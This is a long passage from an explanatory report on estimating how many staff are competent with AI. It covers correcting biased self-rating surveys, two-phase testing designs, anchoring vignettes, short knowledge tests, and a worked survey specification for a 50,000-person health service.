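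Work that nobody would have attempted without AI is the hardest to identify in any record. If an analyst uses AI to write a report she would never have had time to write otherwise, the log contains the finished report but no earlier version to compare it with. She may say that AI saved her two weeks, because the report would have taken that long by hand, but her employer did not get two weeks of her time back. METR's dashboard example shows the same problem on a smaller scale, so METR distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value.

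An employer can still learn a lot by comparing survey answers with logs for the same people over the same period. Suppose 1,000 staff answer, 60% say they used AI in the past month, and the employer's system has records of use for 35% of the 1,000. If each record is attributed to the right person, at least 35% used AI. The other 25 points could reflect personal accounts, borrowed logins, faulty memory or exaggeration. The employer could ask the staff who reported use but have no record which tool they used, and promise not to punish them for using an unapproved one. That would help separate personal accounts from the other explanations, which a question about hours saved would not do.

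## Estimating real competence from a survey percentage

Records can show that a nurse opened an AI tool, but rarely whether she used it well. So an official with a survey in which 60% of staff say they are ready for AI still has to estimate how many are competent. What the official can work out depends on what other data are available. With only a correlation between self-ratings and test scores, the official can work out how well the ratings rank people by competence. An official who also knows how often competent and incompetent people say they are ready can estimate how many are competent. An official who can test some of the respondents can combine the results with the survey and see how much the survey adds to the estimate. A spreadsheet is enough for nearly all of these calculations.

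### How well self-ratings sort people

Suppose a manager gives AI projects to the half of her staff who rate themselves higher. The chance that one of them would also be in the better half on a test is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. Earlier sections used the same formula for the chance that the higher of two self-raters scores higher. Dunlap (1994), in *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations*, devised it as a way to explain correlations to people without statistical training, and Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, sets out both readings. Among fathers and sons whose heights Karl Pearson recorded in the 1890s, the correlation was 0.40, so a man taller than average had a 63% chance of having a son taller than average.

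The formula comes from what is usually called Sheppard's theorem, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) restate in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*. If self-ratings and competence jointly follow a bell curve with correlation r, the share of people above average on both is 1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π). Half of people have above-average self-ratings, so dividing that share by 1/2 gives the chance that someone in this half is also above average in competence.

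The table applies the formula to three correlations from earlier sections. The last column shows the result for a manager who picks only the top tenth of self-raters, under the same bell-curve assumption. That column has no short formula, but statistical software can calculate it.

| Correlation | Where it comes from | Top half of self-raters who test in the top half | Top tenth of self-raters who test in the top tenth |
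|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Picking at random | 50% | 10% |
| 0.055 | Verí's average for AI | 52% | 12% |
| 0.29 | Average for other fields | 59% | 21% |
| 0.47 | Radiation oncology staff | 66% | 31% |

If the correlation between self-ratings and competence is 0.29, a manager who picks the 100 highest self-raters from a staff of 200 gets about 59 people from the more competent half and 41 from the less competent half. If she wants the 20 most competent people, picking the 20 highest self-raters would get her about four of them, compared with two if she picked 20 people at random.

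These figures assume that the scale is fine enough to divide people in half, and many scales aren't. More than half of the radiation staff Malone and colleagues tested rated their AI knowledge "basic", so their answers can't divide the group in half. The figures also assume bell curves. An analyst can avoid that assumption if a study reports Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of people that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the higher self-rater in a random pair scores higher with probability (1 + tau)/2.

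### How many people are competent

To estimate a number, the official can treat the answer "I am ready" as an imperfect medical test. Its sensitivity is the share of competent people who say they are ready. Its specificity is the share of people who are not competent and say they are not ready. Some competent people say yes and some who are not competent also say yes, so

share saying ready = sensitivity × competent share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − competent share)

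Solving for the competent share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

competent share = (share saying ready + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) derive this estimator in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. The earlier vocabulary correction for invented terms is a special case that assumes people always claim the terms they know (a sensitivity of 1). Its false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity.

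Suppose 60% of 2,000 staff say they are ready, the sensitivity is 0.75 and the specificity is 0.45. The competent share is (0.60 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.45 − 1), which is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. In numbers of people:

| | Competent | Not competent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say they are ready | 375 | 825 | 1,200 |
| Say they are not ready | 125 | 675 | 800 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

Only 375 (about 31%) of the 1,200 who say they are ready are competent. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for this share, which is the sensitivity times the share who are competent, divided by the share who say they are ready. Self-reports are still somewhat informative, since only 16% of those who say they are not ready are competent. But a hospital that let everyone who felt ready supervise an AI tool would be wrong about more than two-thirds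 of them.

#### Why the estimate is fragile

Raising the specificity from 0.45 to 0.50 increases the estimated share of practitioners who are competent from 25% to 40%. The table shows the estimates for other plausible rates, always with 60% saying they are ready.

| | Specificity 0.40 | Specificity 0.45 | Specificity 0.50 | Specificity 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.65 | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
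| Sensitivity 0.75 | 0% | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| Sensitivity 0.85 | 0% | 17% | 29% | 38% |

The same 60% headline is consistent with a workforce that has no competent staff and with one in which three-quarters are competent. The range is this wide because the formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is small when competent and incompetent people give similar answers. In the worked example it is 0.20, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the 60% by five. A survey of 1,000 randomly chosen staff has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, which becomes about 15 points after the correction. The estimate is therefore 25%, give or take 15 points, even if the sensitivity and specificity are exactly right.

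The correction requires the measure's sensitivity and specificity, and according to Edwards and colleagues, a lack of suitable information about these is perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa (5.3%) had a positive rapid HIV test, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. The specificity came from another study, in which the rapid test wrongly classed one of 32 women without HIV as positive. Without that one mistake, the corrected figure would have been about 5.6%. The 2.4% estimate had a standard error of 3.7 points, even though the test was far more accurate than people's opinions of their own readiness.

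The studies of AI self-ratings covered earlier report correlations, not sensitivity and specificity, so the rates used here are assumptions, though not especially pessimistic ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows how to convert such rates into a correlation, which is about 0.18 in the worked example. This figure is only roughly comparable with 0.29 or 0.055, because correlations between two yes/no measures tend to be lower than correlations between the more detailed scores they are based on.

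The rates also depend on a pass mark, because the formula needs a definite line between competent and not competent. No pass mark for AI at work has been tested well enough to rely on. The 12-question test whose results dominate Verí's average has published cut-off scores of 4 and 11, but these identify roughly the lowest and highest 15% of German-speaking adults, not what a ward sister needs to know to supervise a diagnostic tool.

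The formula can at least rule out some assumptions. The share of staff who say they are ready must lie between 1 − specificity and the sensitivity, because it is an average of how often competent and incompetent staff say so. If 60% say they are ready, the rates can't be 50% among incompetent staff and 55% among competent staff. Combinations like that give a competent share above 100% or below zero. Edwards and colleagues recommend leaving them out and reporting the estimates for the remaining plausible rates. For most readiness surveys, those estimates will vary so widely that the headline percentage is little guide to how many staff are competent.

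Non-response still needs its own adjustment. Edwards and colleagues first weighted their sample to account for the women who had refused the test, then applied the correction.

### What a large survey adds to a small test

An organiser who can test some of the respondents no longer needs rates from elsewhere. Suppose a health service surveys 10,000 staff and then tests 400 of them, chosen at random:

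| | Tested | Passed | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had said they were ready | 250 | 100 | 40% |
| Had said they were not ready | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| Total | 400 | 130 | 32.5% |

The test alone gives an estimate of 32.5%. But 62.5% of the tested staff had said they were ready, compared with 60% of everyone surveyed, so by chance the tested group includes slightly too many people who said they were ready. The pass rate was 40% among those who said they were ready and 20% among the rest. Applying these rates to the full survey gives 0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 20%, or 32%.

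Survey statisticians call this a two-phase design: many people answer a cheap question, and a few of them also take an expensive measurement. In *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, Mozer (2026) traces the estimators for this design to the 1970s and shows that they are algebraically the same as prediction-powered inference, a recent machine-learning method that uses an AI model's guesses in place of the cheap question. With a few hundred tests, the estimate is close to unbiased however badly staff judge themselves, because the test results correct for their misjudgments.

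The survey can still make the estimate more precise. Its variance (the square of its standard error) is proportional to

(1 − r²)/n + r²/N

where n is the number of people tested, N is the number surveyed, including those tested, and r is the correlation between self-ratings and test results. This is a rearrangement of the formula Chen and colleagues give for the best possible use of the cheap measure. The first term covers the differences in competence that self-ratings can't predict, and only more tests reduce it. The second covers the differences that self-ratings do predict, and more survey answers reduce that one.

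With 400 tests, 10,000 survey answers and r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.91/400 + 0.09/10,000, or 0.002284. Testing without a survey has a variance proportional to 1/n, so it would take 1/0.002284, or about 438, tests to be equally precise. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines this number as the effective sample size. Surveying 10,000 people therefore adds as much precision as testing about 38 more.

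| Correlation | Equivalent number of tests | What the survey of 10,000 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.055 | 401 | 1 extra test |
| 0.1 | 404 | 4 extra tests |
| 0.3 | 438 | 38 extra tests |
| 0.47 | 508 | 108 extra tests |
| 0.6 | 611 | 211 extra tests |

In the health service's results, the correlation (r) between saying ready and passing is about 0.21. The survey adds as much precision as 17 extra tests and narrows the margin of error from 4.6 points to 4.5. Asking more people would hardly help. At r = 0.3, the 10,000 answers are worth 38 extra tests, and an unlimited number would be worth only 40. Chen and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a survey much larger than the test reduces the number of tests needed by a fraction r², which is 9% at r = 0.3 and 0.3% at Verí's average.

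The r in these formulas should be the observed correlation, because no questionnaire is perfectly reliable. Correcting r for measurement error, as the section on other fields described, would estimate how much a perfectly reliable questionnaire could add.

#### Two ways to lose precision

A simpler method, the difference estimator in Mozer's title, subtracts the average overstatement in self-ratings from the survey percentage. Among the 400, 62.5% said they were ready and 32.5% passed, so self-ratings run 30 points too high, and subtracting 30 from the survey's 60% gives 30%. This estimate is also unbiased, but it gives self-ratings full weight as predictions of competence, even though confident staff were only 20 points more likely to pass. As a result, its margin of error is nearly 6 points, which is wider than if the survey were ignored altogether.

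Weighting the answers by how well they predict test results avoids that problem, but the analyst has to estimate the weight from the same small test. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, if scores follow a bell curve and the survey is very large, adding the survey answers improves the estimate only when the correlation r is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of tests. With 400 tests the threshold is 0.05, just below Verí's average of 0.055, and with 100 tests it is 0.10. A more careful version, which estimates the weight from one half of the test results and applies it to the other half, has a threshold of 0.07 with 400 tests. Mani and colleagues found that analysts who skip this splitting tend to report margins of error that are too narrow. For AI self-ratings like the ones Verí pooled, an organiser with a few hundred test results might as well report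 those results alone.

The estimate depends on the tested staff being a random sample of those surveyed. If 800 people are invited to take the test and only the 400 least nervous turn up, the results overstate competence, and the survey can correct only the part of that error that self-ratings predict.

### When trends and comparisons survive

A survey can correctly measure a change in competence even if it gets the level wrong, as long as people make the same errors each time. For example, if every employee overrates herself by 20 marks both this year and next, the difference between the two averages is correct.

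With yes/no answers, constant error rates also shrink the measured change. In the workforce where 25% are competent and 60% say they are ready, if the competent share rises to 35% while sensitivity stays at 0.75 and specificity at 0.45, the share saying ready rises only to 62%. The 10-point gain in competence appears as a 2-point gain in the survey because it is again multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.2. The difference between two random surveys of 1,000 people each has a margin of error of about 4 points, so they would probably miss the improvement.

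The Rogan-Gladen correction recovers the full change under the same condition. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of 52 weeks of disease surveillance, uses it for weekly estimates and notes that it is unbiased when the test's characteristics stay constant. A laboratory test behaves much the same from week to week, but the way people judge their own competence may change.

#### What training does to self-ratings

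Training is the most common reason for measuring a change in readiness, and it is also the most likely to change how people answer. A course can raise confidence without raising competence. It can also teach people how much there is to know, so that they judge themselves by a stricter standard. The table compares three possible results of a course for the same starting workforce. In the last column, the analyst applies the sensitivity and specificity from before the course to the survey taken after it.

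| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Truly competent | Say they are ready | Analyst's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 0.75 | 0.45 | 25% | 60% | 25% |
| Staff learn and answer as before | 0.75 | 0.45 | 35% | 62% | 35% |
| Staff gain only confidence | 0.80 | 0.40 | 25% | 65% | 50% |
| Staff learn and become stricter | 0.65 | 0.60 | 35% | 49% | −31% |

The course that taught nothing looks best in both the headline figures and the corrected ones, while the course that taught staff something and made them more self-critical appears to have done harm. An analyst can tell from the impossible −31% that the old rates no longer apply, but the 50% looks reasonable.

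Evaluation researchers call this change in standards response-shift bias. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, warned that it can invalidate even properly controlled experiments, because training changes how the trained group uses the scale but not how the control group does. Random assignment can't prevent this because the change comes after the groups are assigned. *Back to the future*, a 2020 article on the subject, treats the existence of the bias as undisputed and describes cases where people rate themselves lower after a programme even though their understanding has grown.

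The usual remedy is a retrospective pretest. After the course, people rate what they know now and what they knew before it, so both ratings use the same standard. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* (Nakonezny and Rodgers) compared this with the conventional before-and-after design and with an objective measure of change. It found moderate evidence of a response shift, or change in the standard people rate themselves by, in the group that received the training. The retrospective ratings agreed better with the objective measure. The shift was smaller where each point on the scale had an explicit description. Readiness surveys could easily add such descriptions, since "I can find errors in an AI summary of a patient's notes" leaves less room for a change of standard than "good".

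A retrospective pretest corrects only for changes in the standard people rate themselves by. People who have just spent two days on a course may want to believe that it helped, and this can lead them to rate their earlier selves lower. Evaluations of AI training already rely on self-assessed gains. In *Evaluating AI Courses*, Laupichler, Aster and colleagues (2023) adapted an AI literacy questionnaire for this purpose and report preliminary evidence that it can validly evaluate what people learn. The meta-analysis by Sitzmann and colleagues is a reason for caution, since it found that learners' ratings of their gains matched test results less closely than their ratings of what they knew did.

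#### Comparing groups

Comparing groups also requires that both make errors at the same rates. Suppose 35% of the staff on one ward are competent and 25% on another, with the error rates from the worked example. The first ward reports 62% ready and the second 60%. If incompetent staff on the second ward say they are ready 59% of the time instead of 55%, that ward reports 63% and appears more competent. So a four-point difference in how often incompetent staff say they are ready can reverse a ten-point difference in competence.

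Testing some respondents solves this only if the analyst corrects each group separately. Suppose a health service sends a random half of its staff on an AI course, and self-ratings out of 100 exceed test scores by 10 marks among untrained staff and by 18 among trained staff. If the analyst tests equal numbers from each group and subtracts the overall average of 14 from everyone's rating, the course appears 8 marks more effective than it was. Mozer shows that the bias from using one correction for everyone in a randomized trial depends only on the difference between the groups' errors, so testing 4,000 people instead of 400 would not reduce it.

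Correcting each group separately removes the bias but requires more tests. If the health service tests 200 people in each group and about 30% of them pass, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is about 9 points. For the workforce as a whole, the same 400 tests give a margin of about 4.5 points.

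## Designing a survey that measures competence

An organisation that commissions its own survey can collect evidence that most published surveys lack. The cheapest way to improve a survey is to change only its questions. It costs more to give staff a short test or a task from their own job, or to compare their answers with records.

### Questions about recent behaviour

The easiest change is to replace broad questions about confidence with questions about something recent and specific. A survey could ask a nurse, "Think of the last AI-written summary you signed. What did you compare it with first?" She can probably remember that one event, but she may still misremember it or give the answer that makes her look careful. Even an honest answer doesn't show whether she would have spotted a mistake.

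Even technical staff struggle with survey questions that require arithmetic. About two-thirds of respondents to METR's survey gave at least one answer that METR's checks flagged as suspect, most often a breakdown of working time that added up to 150% or more. METR also worded two questions about the value of AI so that their answers should match, but the answers differed. It recommends defining the quantity more carefully, shortening the questionnaire, asking managers rather than individual staff, and surveying the same people again later. Managers see more people's work, though their estimates are also opinions.

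Giving each person a random part of the questionnaire shortens it for them without cutting any questions from the survey. *The German Artificial Intelligence Experience and Attitude Survey (AIEAS)* (Gnambs, Griese and Zinn, 2026) did this for its items on AI in work, healthcare and education.

Foils, which are questions about made-up terms, add a minute or two to the survey. They help the organiser estimate how freely each group claims knowledge, but not whether its members can use a tool.

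### Self-reports of checking habits

One self-report questionnaire does predict how well people perform on a task with AI. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025) developed the 13-item Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. Its items cover whether people verify AI output, want to understand how AI works, and reflect on the consequences of relying on it.

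In the last of their six studies, 191 adults completed the scale and then judged 12 statements from a chatbot, half of them false. Some statements came with a link to a useful source, and others had no link, a broken one or an irrelevant one. Scale scores had a correlation of 0.25 with accuracy, explaining about 6% of the variation. This correlation is well above the average Verí found for self-rated AI knowledge, but slightly below the average for other fields. A plausible reason is that the scale covers habits the task required, whereas most readiness surveys have people rate their general skill.

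The scoring weakens the result because it counted "unsure" as wrong, so a participant who guessed would, on average, outscore one who admitted doubt. High scorers had a clear advantage only on statements without a useful link, where they were also less likely to answer "unsure". Lau and colleagues think the high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere, but some may have guessed. The study also did not measure prior knowledge, so some may have already known the answers.

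The scale also predicted how people rated their own work better than how an AI model rated it. After a short writing task on responsible AI, scale scores correlated at about 0.29 with the writers' ratings of how deeply they had reflected, and at 0.18 with the model's ratings. The researchers suggest using the scale to find people who need support, but note that nobody has tested its predictions in applied settings. For an anonymous survey, the scale is a better choice than a general confidence question, but it is too weak for choosing who may supervise an AI tool.

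### Anchoring vignettes

Two people can rate themselves differently because they use the scale differently. An anchoring vignette is a short description of an imaginary person, whom every respondent rates on the same scale they use to rate themselves. Since everyone reads the same description, differences in how they rate that person show differences in how they use the scale.

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposed the method. It quotes the economist Amartya Sen on illness in India. Kerala has the country's highest life expectancy and its highest rate of reported illness, while people in Bihar, which has poor medical facilities, report very little. A ministry that relied on self-reports would send help to Kerala instead of Bihar.

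Suppose nurses rate how good they are at using AI summaries safely, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), and then rate three imaginary colleagues:

- Ana copies the AI summary into the patient's notes without opening the record.
- Ben opens the record only if something in the summary looks odd.
- Carla checks every medicine and date against the record before she signs.

Two nurses, Dina and Eva, give these ratings:

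| | Dina | Eva |
|---|---|---|
| Herself | 4 | 3 |
| Ana | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 |
| Rescaled self-rating | 4 | 5 |

The rescaling rule replaces each nurse's rating of herself with its position among her ratings of the vignettes. With three vignettes there are seven positions:

1. below Ana
2. level with Ana
3. between Ana and Ben
4. level with Ben
5. between Ben and Carla
6. level with Carla
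7. above Carla

Dina puts herself level with Ben, so she gets 4. Eva puts herself between Ben and Carla, so she gets 5. Dina's raw rating was higher only because she marks more generously. With J vignettes there are 2J + 1 positions. Someone who gives two vignettes the same rating may fit several positions, and the analyst then has to record a range.

King and colleagues usually use five to seven vignettes. They recommend asking for the self-rating first and then showing the vignettes in random order, with character names that suit the respondent's culture and sex. Their statistical version of the method costs less because only some respondents need to rate the vignettes.

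The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that people use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the imaginary colleagues, which fails if a nurse judges herself more kindly than she judges Ben. The second is that everyone understands each description in the same way. The second assumption is a particular problem for AI, because a nurse who doesn't know that AI summaries leave things out may think Ana is efficient and Carla is wasting time. The rule can't place that nurse, but her answers show a gap in her knowledge, so organisers should count how many people put the vignettes in the wrong order.

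Vignettes can't correct people's honest mistakes about themselves. If Eva believes she checks most summaries but checks few, her rescaled rating is still too high. When testing is impossible, vignettes are most useful for comparing countries or professions, as in the earlier example of the high-scoring German students who gave themselves the lowest ratings.

### Short knowledge tests

A short test takes more work than a self-report because somebody has to write, try out and replace the questions, and staff need about ten minutes to answer them.

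#### AICOS-S

The largest study in Verí's average used the AICOS-S, the 12-question short form of the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS). For the long form, Markus and colleagues collected 282 questions from published tests and online AI courses, removed duplicates and badly worded questions, and wrote ten new ones, which left 107 to try out. The short form covers six areas, including applying AI, ethics and generative AI. Its norms come from the 2,131 adults in that largest study, whose median score was 8.

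The University of Würzburg's *Items in the AICOS Long Version* marks the questions that the short form uses. In one, the test-taker must pick the application that does not use AI, and the correct answer is a website chatbot with predefined answers. Another tests whether they know that regression is the best method for predicting how many games a basketball team will win, which few ward staff need to know.

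Twelve questions are too few to judge one person. Verí gives the reliability as 0.71. If about two-thirds of answers are right, this implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 marks and a standard error of about 1.5 marks for one person's score. A nurse who scores 8 might therefore average anything from 5 to 11 over many similar tests. Each area has too few questions for a reliable separate score. The low cut-off of 4 is only one mark above the average score from guessing among four options. For a group of 400 staff, though, the test would estimate the average score to within about 0.3 marks, which is precise enough for comparing professions.

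#### GLAT

*GLAT* covers only generative AI, which produces content such as text or images. Its developers drew 25 concepts from 19 documents, wrote a question on each and tried the questions on 200 students. They dropped five that failed to separate strong students from weak ones, then gave the remaining 20 to 355 students and found a reliability of 0.80. The test is most precise for people slightly below the average of those students and less precise for stronger ones, so it is better for finding people who need basic training than for choosing the best candidates for a role.

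GLAT scores predicted how well 83 students interpreted charts with a chatbot, but skill at reading charts predicted it better (a standardised coefficient of 0.32, against 0.22 for GLAT). Similarly, clinical knowledge will probably matter at least as much as AI knowledge when a doctor checks an AI diagnosis.

Not every GLAT question has a clear right answer. One is about whether society should restrict the outputs of generative AI, which is a matter of opinion. Guessing inflates the scores too, and *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) corrects for this with the formula

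corrected score = right answers − wrong answers / (options − 1)

With four options, someone who guesses all 20 answers will get about 5 right and 15 wrong, which gives a corrected score of 0.

### Scenario tasks from the job

In a scenario task, people decide what to do in a situation from their own work. These tasks take longer to write because each role needs its own.

*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (Bogart, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) describes a robotics training programme for the US Navy. The researchers began with an earlier version of the test that Hornberger and colleagues gave to students in three countries. Scores did not rise significantly after the training. The researchers then dropped 17 questions, added 13 and tested a second group. Scores still did not rise significantly, although the trainees had improved on quizzes about each unit. They did worse than before on questions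 about data, possibly because the course had given them practice with data but little of the terminology.

The researchers had also written multiple-choice scenarios for a competition at the end of the second course. In one, an AI system predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, and the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue". Competitors had to recognise that the AI may struggle to learn from inconsistent labels. In the other AI tasks, which were practical, competitors photographed objects from a robot's point of view, explained their choices, and selected and labelled images to train a model that recognises objects.

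| Practical task | Correlation with scenario questions | Correlation with revised knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining their choices | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Training the model | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Collecting and organising images | 0.39 | 0.51 |

These results are promising, but they come from only ten people. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.13 to 0.92 for the highest correlation and about -0.46 to 0.76 for the 0.24 beside it. These intervals overlap so much that the knowledge test could be just as good. Bogart and colleagues also gave the scenarios only after the training, so the study can't show whether the scenarios measure learning. AI experts wrote the scenarios without input from naval experts.

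The researchers don't know whether the scenarios did better because they were set in the navy or because they required analysis instead of recall. If the setting made the difference, a health service would have to pay for separate scenarios for pharmacists, ward nurses and booking clerks. If the analysis did, one well-written set might work for all of them.

### Records and a tested subsample

Records can show how people work when nobody is testing them. If an AI tool drafts clinic letters, the system may log how long each doctor had the draft open and whether she changed it before signing. A doctor who signs hundreds of drafts within seconds, without changes, is probably not reading them. But an unchanged draft may have been right, so the service needs clinicians to compare some signed letters with the patients' records, and their time is expensive.

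Incident reports are hard to interpret because a ward that reports many AI errors may be using the tools badly, or it may be better at noticing errors and more willing to admit them. The reports are useful for coming up with scenarios, but they are a poor way to rank wards.

Testing a random sample of respondents, known as a validation subsample, is the most expensive part of the survey. Survey answers add little precision to a few hundred test results, so a limited budget should fund the tests before a larger mailing.

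Because refusals can bias the results, organisers should choose the people to be tested before the survey opens and concentrate reminders on them.

### Verí's four-layer assessment

Verí proposes an assessment for workplaces that combines several of these methods in four layers:

1. **Knowledge:** a test with right and wrong answers, such as AICOS-S or GLAT.
2. **Checking:** the Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale, with a short verification task where employers need to see people's skill for themselves.
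3. **Reliance:** a questionnaire, completed straight after a realistic task, on whether people used AI reflectively, cautiously, thoughtlessly or collaboratively.
4. **A challenge from the job:** a task that reproduces the decisions a role requires, such as how much access to give an AI system or how to recover from a wrong assumption.

Under Verí's rule, strength in one layer cannot offset failure in another. A practitioner who scores 95, 90, 85 and 20 on the four layers averages 72.5, which would pass if the pass mark were an average of 70. She fails under Verí's rule because of the 20, which might mean that she gave an AI system permission to change patients' records when it only needed to read them.

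Each extra layer makes the rule more likely to fail a competent person by mistake. If a competent clinician has a 90% chance of passing each layer, and the errors are independent, she has only a 66% chance of passing all four. An employer could allow a second attempt, or apply the rule only to errors that could harm a patient.

Verí presents the assessment as a design that needs testing. Nobody has tried it as a whole, set its pass marks or compared its scoring rule with a simple average. The layers also differ in quality because the third relies on people's descriptions of their own behaviour.

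The largest gap is in supervising AI agents. Verí reviewed 24 publications and found no validated test for individuals that covers all the skills involved, though some cover part of them. These skills include granting only the permissions a task needs, noticing when new information makes the plan wrong, returning to an earlier safe state, and checking the work instead of accepting an agent's report that it has finished.

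A health service that uses AI agents would have to write its own task. For example, a booking clerk could ask an agent to rebook 40 patients from a cancelled clinic, then learn halfway through that the clinic is going ahead. Assessors would record whether she stopped the agent, restored the bookings it had already moved, and confirmed the result in the booking system.

### Objections to testing staff

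Test questions about AI go out of date. The AICOS long form includes a question about how to tell whether an online assistant is a person or an AI. The answer marked correct is to make an ironic remark, because people understand irony better. Bogart and colleagues dropped a similar question because current AI systems understand irony well. They also criticise one that assumed humans were better than AI at proving theorems. Questions about lasting principles, such as what to compare an AI summary with, should stay valid longer than questions about what AI can't do. Organisers should review every question before each round, and compare years using only questions that appeared in both and whose answers still hold.

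**Respondents can use AI to answer.** They may not need it, because the published AICOS list and the GLAT paper include the correct answers. Anyone can also practise GLAT through the Education University of Hong Kong's *Self-Test for AI Literacy*. An unsupervised online test is therefore weak evidence of competence, and questions that an organiser wants to reuse should stay secret. Tests of job tasks, however, should often allow AI. If a doctor may use a second AI tool to check a letter at work, she should be able to do so in the test, and assessors should score whether the final letter is right.

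Staff may reasonably suspect that a low score will reach their manager, and refuse to take the test. It should help if an outside body chooses people at random, lets them take the test in paid time, holds the individual scores and sends each score only to the person tested. To keep the scores confidential, the employer can't later use them to decide who supervises an AI tool. That decision needs a separate, longer test that staff know is an assessment.

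A shorter test might also put fewer people off, as *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* suggests.

The hardest objection to answer is that people who know how to work safely may not do so in practice. A realistic task only partly meets this objection, because people who know they are being tested will check more carefully than they do at the end of a night shift. A pass shows that someone can find errors, but not that she usually looks for them. Only a check of ordinary work can show that, and it is worth the expense wherever a missed error could injure someone.

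### A specification for 50,000 staff

Suppose a health service wants to know what share of its 50,000 staff can catch serious errors in AI-written documents, and whether that share differs between four groups. The staff numbers and results below are invented.

#### Sample

The service draws people at random from its payroll and at the same time chooses who will take the test, before anyone has answered a question.

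| Group | Staff | Invited to the questionnaire | Also chosen for the test | Target for completed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 6,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Nurses and midwives | 20,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Other clinical staff | 12,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Managers and office staff | 12,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Total | 50,000 | 8,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

With 400 tests per group, the margin of error for each group is at most about 5 percentage points. Small groups need as many tests as large ones for the same precision, so the service gives each group the same number of tests and weights the results by group size. If 50% of doctors, 35% of nurses, 30% of other clinical staff and 25% of office staff pass, the weighted result is 33%, with a margin of about 2.5 points. The unweighted average would be 35%. The margin on a difference between two groups is about 6.5 points,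 so the service should not announce that nurses did better than other clinical staff.

Refusals could distort the result more than sampling error. If a third of those chosen don't take the test and their pass rate would have been 15 points lower than the others', the result will be 5 points too high. Raising participation from 67% to 85% would cut that error to about 2 points, so it is a better use of money than testing more volunteers.

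#### Questionnaire and test

| Part | Content | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire, for everyone invited | AI use in the past seven days; what they checked the last AI output against; self-ratings on three tasks, with a description for each point on the scale; eight real AI terms and four foils; access to tools and training | 10 minutes |
| Knowledge test, for the subsample | 12 multiple-choice questions, half of them kept for the following year | 10 minutes |
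| Checking task, for the subsample | Eight AI-written documents from the person's own kind of work, four of which contain one serious error | 30 minutes |

The questionnaire omits anchoring vignettes because the test measures competence directly. They would be worth adding if the service wanted to compare itself with a foreign service that cannot test its staff.

In the checking task, staff decide whether each of eight documents is safe to sign. Four are correct, so that someone who rejects everything doesn't pass. The service sets a pass mark of seven out of eight before seeing any results, and a good knowledge score can't make up for missing it. Someone who guesses has a 3.5% chance of passing. Someone who judges 90% of such documents correctly passes 81% of the time, and someone who judges 70% correctly passes 26% of the time. Because errors are this frequent, the service can use the task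 to describe groups but must not use it to certify individuals.

Staff take the test in a supervised room on the service's computers. They may use the service's approved AI tools for the checking task but not for the knowledge test.

The service should write more material than it needs and try it out on about 60 staff. GLAT was cut from 25 questions to 20 during development, and Zhang and colleagues cut their test from 25 to 18. It would be sensible to write 18 questions to keep 12, and 12 documents per group to keep eight. Two clinicians should independently confirm that each planted error is serious and that the documents without planted errors are correct.

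#### Check on ordinary work

Each year, reviewers compare 400 randomly chosen documents that staff have already signed with the original records. If 5% contain a serious AI error that nobody corrected, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. The service can also ask respondents for permission to match their answers with its AI tool logs.

#### Cost in staff time

If 5,000 people answer the questionnaire and 1,600 take the test, the survey takes about 1,900 hours of staff time, not counting writing and marking the test. Emailing the same questionnaire to all 50,000 staff and getting 15,000 answers would take 2,500 hours and would not measure competence.

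#### What to publish

- Everything on the earlier list of what a survey report must state, with the numbers for each group.
- The pass rate for each group and overall, with margins of error.
- The average number of correct documents, since a pass rate depends on where the service put the pass mark.
- The share of errors people missed and the share of correct documents they rejected, as separate figures.
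- The correlation between self-ratings and test results within each group, because few studies have measured it among practitioners.
- The share of people who claimed to know each foil.
- The results of the check on signed documents, next to the test results.
- The questions and documents that the service has retired, with a description of the ones it is keeping secret.

The service should not publish results for single wards or for groups with fewer than about 100 tests. A fair headline would be "About a third of staff reliably caught serious errors in AI-written documents in our test", and the first paragraph should give the range of 31% to 36%.

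## Setting the weight for a policy decision

Few officials can commission a survey like the one for 50,000 staff. Most have a decision due soon and a percentage that someone else collected, and they need to know how much weight to give it. Four grades of weight are enough for most purposes.

| Weight | What the decision-maker does with the result | Example |
|---|---|---|
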